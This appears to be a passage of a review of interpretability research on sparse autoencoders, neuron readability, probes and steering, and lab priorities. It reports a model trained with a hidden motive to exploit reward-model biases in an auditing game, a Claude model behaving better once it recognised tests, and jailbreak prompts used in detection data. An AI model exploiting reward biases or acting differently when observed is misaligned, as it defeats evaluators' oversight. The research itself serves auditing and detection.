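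The first two steps make partly incompatible assumptions. The theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, so it doesn't cover superposition, which is the main reason for the second step. It also assumes dense variables, whereas sparse coding needs sparse ones. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. The theorem also applies only to a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, and only to variables that matter for its task, so a classifier of dogs and cats need not encode the colour of a sofa in the image.

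They also tested additivity directly. They passed pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together through the vision network ViT-B/16, then compared the sum of the first two activations with the third. They did the same with real photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Across ten examples, the sum resembled the combined picture's activation significantly more than the two separate activations resembled each other (p < 10⁻⁵). The same comparison on pixels showed no significant effect (p ≈ 0.88).

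This is direct evidence against the third step of the pessimist's argument, because the network made something additive that was not additive in the pixels. But the test is lenient. Suppose the two separate activations have length 1 and are at right angles, and the combined activation is their sum plus a third vector of length 1 at right angles to both. The sum then has a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the combined activation, while the separate activations have a cosine similarity of 0 to each other. Yet a third of the combined activation's squared length comes from neither object.

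Some of the remainder must carry information about which features belong together. If an activation were only the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle with a red square would produce the same activation as a red triangle with a blue square. Klindt and colleagues list this "binding problem" as unsolved. A network that can tell the two pictures apart needs more than those four directions, perhaps including one for "blue triangle". Some of the combined atoms that look like artefacts of the sparsity penalty could therefore match directions the network uses.

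### Variables that are usually active together

A network could add its variables perfectly even if they aren't sparse. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that good summary variables combine freely and are often active together. He imagines a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The remaining layers draw the animal using only those numbers, so they have no variable for "giraffe". Setting the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn would make the network draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

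Bushnaq expects that an SAE trained on the drawing layers would find "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger one would add "fat giraffe". The L1 penalty is a reason to expect this. If an animal has a strength of 1 on each of the fifty variables, and their directions are at right angles, the true code has an L1 norm of 50. A single atom aligned with the animal's activation vector needs a coefficient of only √50, or about 7.1.

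The argument assumes that networks which generalise well compress their inputs into a small set of freely combining variables, and that most of these variables are active on most inputs. The second assumption suits a network with a single task better than a language model, which handles a huge range of tasks but only a few at once, so that a variable such as the length of an animal's tail is irrelevant to most text.

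Suppose a language model has 1,000 tasks with fifty variables each, and works on one task at a time. Only 50 of its 50,000 variables, or 0.1 per cent, are active at once. By the earlier rule, k ln(m/k), a solver would need about 345 dimensions, ignoring constants. A dictionary with an atom for each of 1,000 cases in every task would need a million atoms, so a smaller dictionary might do better with the true variables. However, it would have to allow at least 50 active atoms, and a large enough dictionary would still do better with atoms for whole animals.

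A network that responds correctly to new combinations of values that have no atoms in the dictionary would be evidence for Bushnaq's view. Feucht and colleagues' work on months gives some support to the first premise, since Llama used the same 28 neurons to add months as for other sums. Specific atoms, such as "giraffe", would be evidence against Bushnaq's view if nobody could reproduce their effects on the network by changing more general variables.

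### Three things an atom can match

The "giraffe" atom is a failure by one standard and a success by two others, because researchers use dictionary learning to look for different things:

| Target | What an atom should match | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variables of the world | Something in the input, such as a request for a giraffe | Labelled inputs |
| Variables the network uses | A quantity that later layers compute with | The effect of changing that quantity |
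| Atoms that rebuild activations | No particular variable, as long as the sum is accurate | Reconstruction error |

Suppose the drawing network uses only two numbers, height and neck length, and represents every giraffe as (4, 3). An atom with the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a coefficient of 5 reconstructs this activation exactly. If the atom is active only for giraffes, it matches a real variable, whether the animal is a giraffe, but the next layer uses height and neck length separately.

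Deleting the atom would not expose the mistake, because it would set both numbers to zero and ruin the drawing, just as deleting a real "giraffe" variable would. A better test is to raise the height to 5 and leave the neck at 3. If the network draws a taller animal with the same neck, it is using the two numbers separately. Random networks are a less artificial example of atoms that match the world without matching anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists SAEs among several methods with this problem.

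Even accurate reconstruction has been hard to achieve. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct therefore affected the model's predictions, even if the atoms had convincing labels.

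The pessimist observes that dictionaries trained on data fail to find some variables of the world, and draws a conclusion from this about the variables a network uses. Neither an experiment on pixels nor a dictionary atom with a good label can settle whether that conclusion is true.

### Does everything have a direction?

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence supports the weak hypothesis that some of a network's variables are directions, but he doubts the strong hypothesis that all of them are. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes his distinction.

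Smith's main premise is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store as a variable. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched far ahead. The choice must appear somewhere inside the program, but the reason may have no variable. Smith also points out that a variable can have a clear role without corresponding to anything in the input or output, as a loop counter does in an ordinary program. Someone who labels atoms by looking at the texts that activate them could easily misread such a variable.

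If a list of atoms, with rules for how they interact, predicted everything a network did, that would be strong evidence against Smith. It would be evidence for Smith if some behaviour remained unexplained no matter how good the dictionary became. So far, some behaviour is unexplained, but the faults of SAEs could also be the reason, so this doesn't settle whether Smith is right.

Hewitt's experiments use steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Under the linear hypothesis, a longer vector should mean more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should mean both concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four lengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors where each vector steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered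 it towards an unrelated third task.

These results show that a language model's response to a direction can be very non-linear. They are weaker evidence about the variables the model normally uses, because Hewitt optimised the vectors to have this effect. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" direction, and that vectors from SAEs are no more clearly natural. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear but advises against relying on this in safety work. In dictionary learning, an atom's effect at one strength may therefore not predict its effect at another.

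### Are the neurons already readable?

Researchers turned to dictionary learning because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and superposition was the leading explanation. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, and presents the new view as a working hypothesis.

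The argument concerns neurons in particular parts of a transformer, the usual design for language models. A transformer passes information between layers in a running total called the residual stream. Each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Some of the evidence comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated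 things.

Cammarata also re-examined the original examples. One neuron responded to cats and cars because it detected a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In another example, a car detector fed into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and colleagues once thought this meant the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover, but Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads this combination.

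Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures had grown from a single pattern during training. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. If an auditor counts any such chain of associations as one job, few neurons will appear mixed.

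Other groups have found supporting evidence with stricter tests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They kept some neurons and set all the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits made of SAE atoms were no sparser. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better measure of each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

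*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. Turning off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised loss by only 2.9 per cent. Short descriptions distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is an easy test because few random passages come close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, using descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage from turning the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

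*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

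### How far the neuron results reach

The news report on Cammarata's essay also includes sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at below 0.01 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

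inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models. The study measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even Goodfire's model needed 12 per cent of its active neurons, once the count included a block that Goodfire had left untouched.

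This suggests that a full explanation of one prediction would be extremely long. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, compared with the 40 to 200 active atoms of many SAEs. The comparison favors the SAEs because it ignores whatever they fail to reconstruct. The result doesn't refute the claim that individual neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

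The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Neurons that are readable on ordinary text would be less useful for safety if their descriptions failed on unusual inputs. Contrary evidence also comes from AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that AlexNet's principal components give more complete and interpretable explanations than its neurons.

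Mixed neurons are also distinct from superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, so they don't prove it on their own. Suppose two variables in a two-neuron layer have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both variables, but there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are no more variables than dimensions.

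Superposition could also exist in one part of a network and not in another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, the usual reason for dictionary learning doesn't apply to MLP neurons but still applies to the residual stream, where many SAEs operate.

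Even there, the network supplies part of a dictionary. Each neuron's fixed vector can serve as an atom and its activation as the coefficient, so neither has to be learned or estimated. The neurons add exactly the weighted sum of these vectors to the residual stream, and later layers receive that sum. This avoids reconstruction error and differences between dictionary training runs. But a variable can still be spread over several neurons, as in Llama's month sums, and Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question. If they matter a lot, researchers will still need a method for finding them.

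## Performance on practical tasks and what researchers use now

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by what they can do with it. If an SAE atom matches a network's variable for "this request is harmful", the atom should be active on harmful requests, including unfamiliar kinds, and changing its coefficient should change the network's response. Researchers can test both predictions without knowing the network's other variables.

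SAE results need a baseline, because even SAEs with random components score well on some tests. The usual baseline is a linear probe trained on labelled examples for detection, and a steering vector or a plain instruction in the prompt for changing behaviour. An SAE that has found the network's real variables should perform at least nearly as well as these simple methods.

### Detecting harmful requests

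In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this kind. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, and expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses the whole activation can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas one limited to a few atoms should have to rely on the relevant concepts.

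The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also embedded harmful text in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar data came from other collections and included two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms for key words. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

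Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single atom did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 atoms fitted the training data and worked on new prompts from the same sources, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had expected.

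The public SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which removes the limit on the number of atoms. These probes scored lower than probes on the original activations, by the amounts shown in the table.

| SAE | Training data | New prompts, same sources | Unfamiliar data |
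|---|---|---|---|
| Public Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means the probe puts about one pair of prompts in twenty in the wrong order, compared with one in a thousand for the original activations. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so testing only on familiar data would not have revealed the problem.

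Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, or its atoms may capture them only roughly. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few variables, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many atoms to express it. Finally, accidental patterns in the data may be real variables with accurate atoms, so limiting a probe to a few atoms would not stop it from using them. The first two explanations are faults in the SAE, while the other two could hold even if every atom were correct.

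### Scarce data, wrong labels and steering

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using the 113 datasets that later appeared in Chanin's audit. They chose four conditions in which ordinary probes might struggle: few labelled examples, classes of very unequal size, incorrect labels, and test data that differ from the training data. With few examples, many directions in activation space separate the two classes perfectly, but most of them will fail on new data. A dictionary of meaningful atoms should help by narrowing the set of directions to choose from.

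SAE probes did win on some datasets. To test whether these wins meant that SAEs contributed something other methods lacked, Kantamneni and Engels compared ensembles of methods with and without SAE probes. No ensemble with SAE probes was consistently better. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, and possibly when data were scarce. They also did better on simple concepts for which the SAE had one highly relevant atom.

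A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline. For example, an SAE probe that uses each atom's highest value in a passage sometimes beats a linear probe that reads a single token. But an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to does about as well as the SAE probe.

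Results on changing a model's behaviour have been similar. Smith and colleagues cite negative findings from AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 steering benchmark, and from Farrell and colleagues' work on making a model forget something it has learned. In one of the few successes, SAEs beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text, when labelled data were scarce. But the DeepMind team considers such cases niche or contrived, because the concept is simple and an SAE is likely to have an atom for it.

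A case closer to real use comes from the testing of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test" from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The vector might itself have contained something related to misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts this. A year earlier, the team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

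### Known and unknown concepts

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the probing experiments test. He argues that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into meaningful variables, a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs.

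A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is something people need to detect, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. SAE probes that performed nearly as well would have been acceptable, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

Another commenter in Marks's exchange with the team pointed out that a linear probe is trained on the labels and an SAE is not. The network may also use a concept that overlaps with the labellers' idea of harmful intent without matching it exactly. An atom for the network's concept would then score lower on the labels even though it was correct. This is the earlier distinction between variables of the world and variables the network uses. The commenter suggested that predicting what the network will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, would be a better test. The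 DeepMind labels describe the prompt, so they stay the same whether or not the model refuses.

Marks also proposes using SAEs to remove a bias like the one in the spurious correlation test. If all the doctors in a classifier's training data are men and all the nurses are women, no labels separate gender from profession, so a supervised probe can't isolate either one. A person can still pick out the gender atoms by their descriptions and turn them off. Marks and others had made this work, but a later study found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, though he still thinks the approach could work where deleting words would not.

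The most common defence of SAEs is that they help people find things they weren't looking for. A probe needs someone to name the concept and label examples, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts to inspect. One of the DeepMind researchers compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing a network's true directions. A dictionary can be incomplete and partly wrong and still serve this purpose, as long as researchers check the candidates by other means.

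In an early version of the harmful-intent project, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at the atoms that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca and found that one of them seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and saw that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team removed this and other differences in format before running the main experiment.

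The evidence for this case is good, because anyone can confirm the finding by reading the prompts, whatever the atom represents. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the linear probes benefited from data that the SAEs had helped to clean. The team is not sure it would have noticed the problem without the SAE, except by reading the data by hand. But Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws by running a linear probe over a large body of text and looking at the passages that activated it most strongly.

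They also found an atom that tracked whether sentences were grammatical in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality. The atom was about as accurate as the dataset's labels, many of which were wrong. So an SAE can help researchers find errors in the labels they would use to evaluate it.

### Better codes for language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the poor results on unfamiliar data to the way SAEs are built and trained, not to sparse coding itself. They also argue that linear probes have a weakness, because a boundary that is flat in the true variables may not be flat in the activations.

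A small example shows why. Suppose three variables in a plane have directions (0.71, 0.71), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we train a linear probe to detect the first. The probe must classify the empty input at (0, 0) as negative, along with the other two variables alone, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first variable appears alone at a strength of 0.6, the activation is about (0.42, 0.42), which lies inside the triangle formed by those three negative points. The probe's score there is a weighted average of its scores at the corners, so it must classify this point as negative too. A solver with the right dictionary and an L1 penalty finds the correct code, because using the first direction alone gives the lowest penalty.

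Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned a dictionary by alternating between running a classical solver and updating the dictionary, then tested this method on sparse probing tasks for two language models. On Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method that beat probes on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. These results are evidence that better training could correct some of the SAEs' poor performance.

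The Gemma result is an improvement over SAEs, which is easier to achieve than an improvement over the linear probes that outperformed them. The geometric argument doesn't explain the DeepMind result either, because the linear probe there scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so harmful intent was easy to read linearly. The SAEs may have scored lower because their dictionaries were poor, or because the concept is made up of many variables. A better solver would not change the latter.

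### The cost of replacing activations

If an SAE captured everything a network uses, its output could replace the network's activations without harming performance. In practice, making this substitution at one layer raises the model's loss, or prediction error. Researchers often report the "loss recovered", which compares this rise with the rise from deleting the layer's activations. Leo Gao, who led *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, calls the resulting numbers misleadingly large.

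For example, suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and deleting the activations raises it to 10. Suppose also that no amount of training could bring the loss below 1.7, and that training with a tenth of the computing power multiplies the part above 1.7 by 1.41. These figures are close to those of the Chinchilla scaling law, which Bushnaq used in the estimate described earlier.

| Loss with the SAE in place | Loss recovered | Computing power for an ordinary model with the same loss |
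|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | All of the original |
| 2.12 | 98.5% | A tenth |
| 2.30 | 96% | A hundredth |

Inserting an SAE that recovers 96 per cent of the loss can therefore raise a model's loss to that of a model trained with 1 per cent of the compute. Bushnaq's estimate, which corresponds roughly to the last two rows, was for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation from atom to atom requires SAEs at several layers, and their errors may add up.

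The conversion is uncertain because the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find. SAEs have also improved since 2024, but at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind still described their reconstruction error as significant, with "no signs of going away". The team added that larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones had failed to reconstruct, so the error isn't just interference between overlapping directions.

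It is less clear how much of this error matters for any one purpose. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, and the DeepMind team came to regret relying on it. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between error and sparsity, but could not tell what a somewhat lower error would let anyone do.

### Describing activations in words

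In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that still aims to reconstruct activations but does not use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short text about it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

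The text in effect replaces the sparse code. An SAE may lack an atom for the concept that matters, such as the model's inference that the user's first language is Russian, but a text can express that concept by combining words.

The reward does not require the text to be meaningful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the two models on summaries of the passages that the activations came from, to start with readable text. Explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after this step and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 with further training. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became gibberish while reconstruction continued to improve, which shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee meaning here, just as it does not for an SAE.

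The main comparison with SAEs is an auditing game. The researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive. The invented training documents described 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned to exploit most of these biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then had to discover that the model was exploiting the biases it had learned about, not just that it added chocolate to recipes.

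In an earlier version of this game, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by finding incriminating text. Marks notes that ordinary semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, also did well.

Both tools in the new comparison were trained only on general text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool, but not the model's training data, found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had an atom for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of biased reward models, so the agents could see individual symptoms but not their common cause.

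The new tool's two models started as copies of the model under investigation, so unlike the SAE, they had already been trained on the invented documents. That is a sensible way to audit a real model, but the comparison then reflects this advantage as well as the difference between sentences and sparse codes. An 85 per cent failure rate is also high, given that the model was designed to be detectable.

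The texts sometimes contain false statements about the passage, such as a quotation that isn't there. A reader can check those against the passage, but false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and confirms them with other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes.

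The more basic limitation is that a paragraph of text doesn't list latent variables. Two different texts might lead to the same reconstruction, and neither has to name the quantities that later layers use. In one test, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a text about a planned rhyme and converted the difference into a steering vector. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time, so the text was connected to the model's plan but not precise enough to control the plan reliably.

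### Why the laboratories changed course

The DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority in March 2025. By December it had also given up its wider goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. It now chooses safety problems first, then tries the simplest methods on them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a complete account of networks' mechanisms towards safety work that should produce benefits within about 18 months.

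It would be easy to read these decisions as a verdict on sparse dictionaries, but only some of the stated reasons concern them:

| Stated reason | Laboratory | Is it about sparse dictionaries? |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs still reconstruct activations with large errors | DeepMind | Yes |
| SAEs lost to simpler methods at probing, unlearning and steering | DeepMind | Yes |
| A complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult | Both | Partly, since it applies to any way of dividing up a network |
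| Networks compensate when researchers turn off a part | DeepMind | No |
| Newer models behave in ways that are more important to study | DeepMind | No |
| Research makes faster progress with regular, practical feedback | DeepMind | No |
| Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down | Anthropic | No |
| Incidents of unwanted behaviour need investigation now | Anthropic | No |

The reasons in the last five rows would still apply if SAEs recovered every variable perfectly, although a perfect SAE would make much of the work easier. Lindsey reports, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor such a model need a way to read its activations, whether or not those activations are sparse sums.

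Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Researchers also use the Jacobian lens, which shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so the lens starts from the network's own computations instead of reconstructing its activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that first groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor results. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Cammarata's group at Goodfire studies neurons directly because it believes they are already readable.

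Researchers still use SAEs alongside these tools. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson were still developing the turn-averaged version in Anthropic's fellowship programme (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). The DeepMind team still recommends SAEs for exploring a model when nobody yet knows what to look for. It credits them and closely related methods with several discoveries, including signs that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. For studying a specific concept, it recommends collecting examples of it and using a simpler method.
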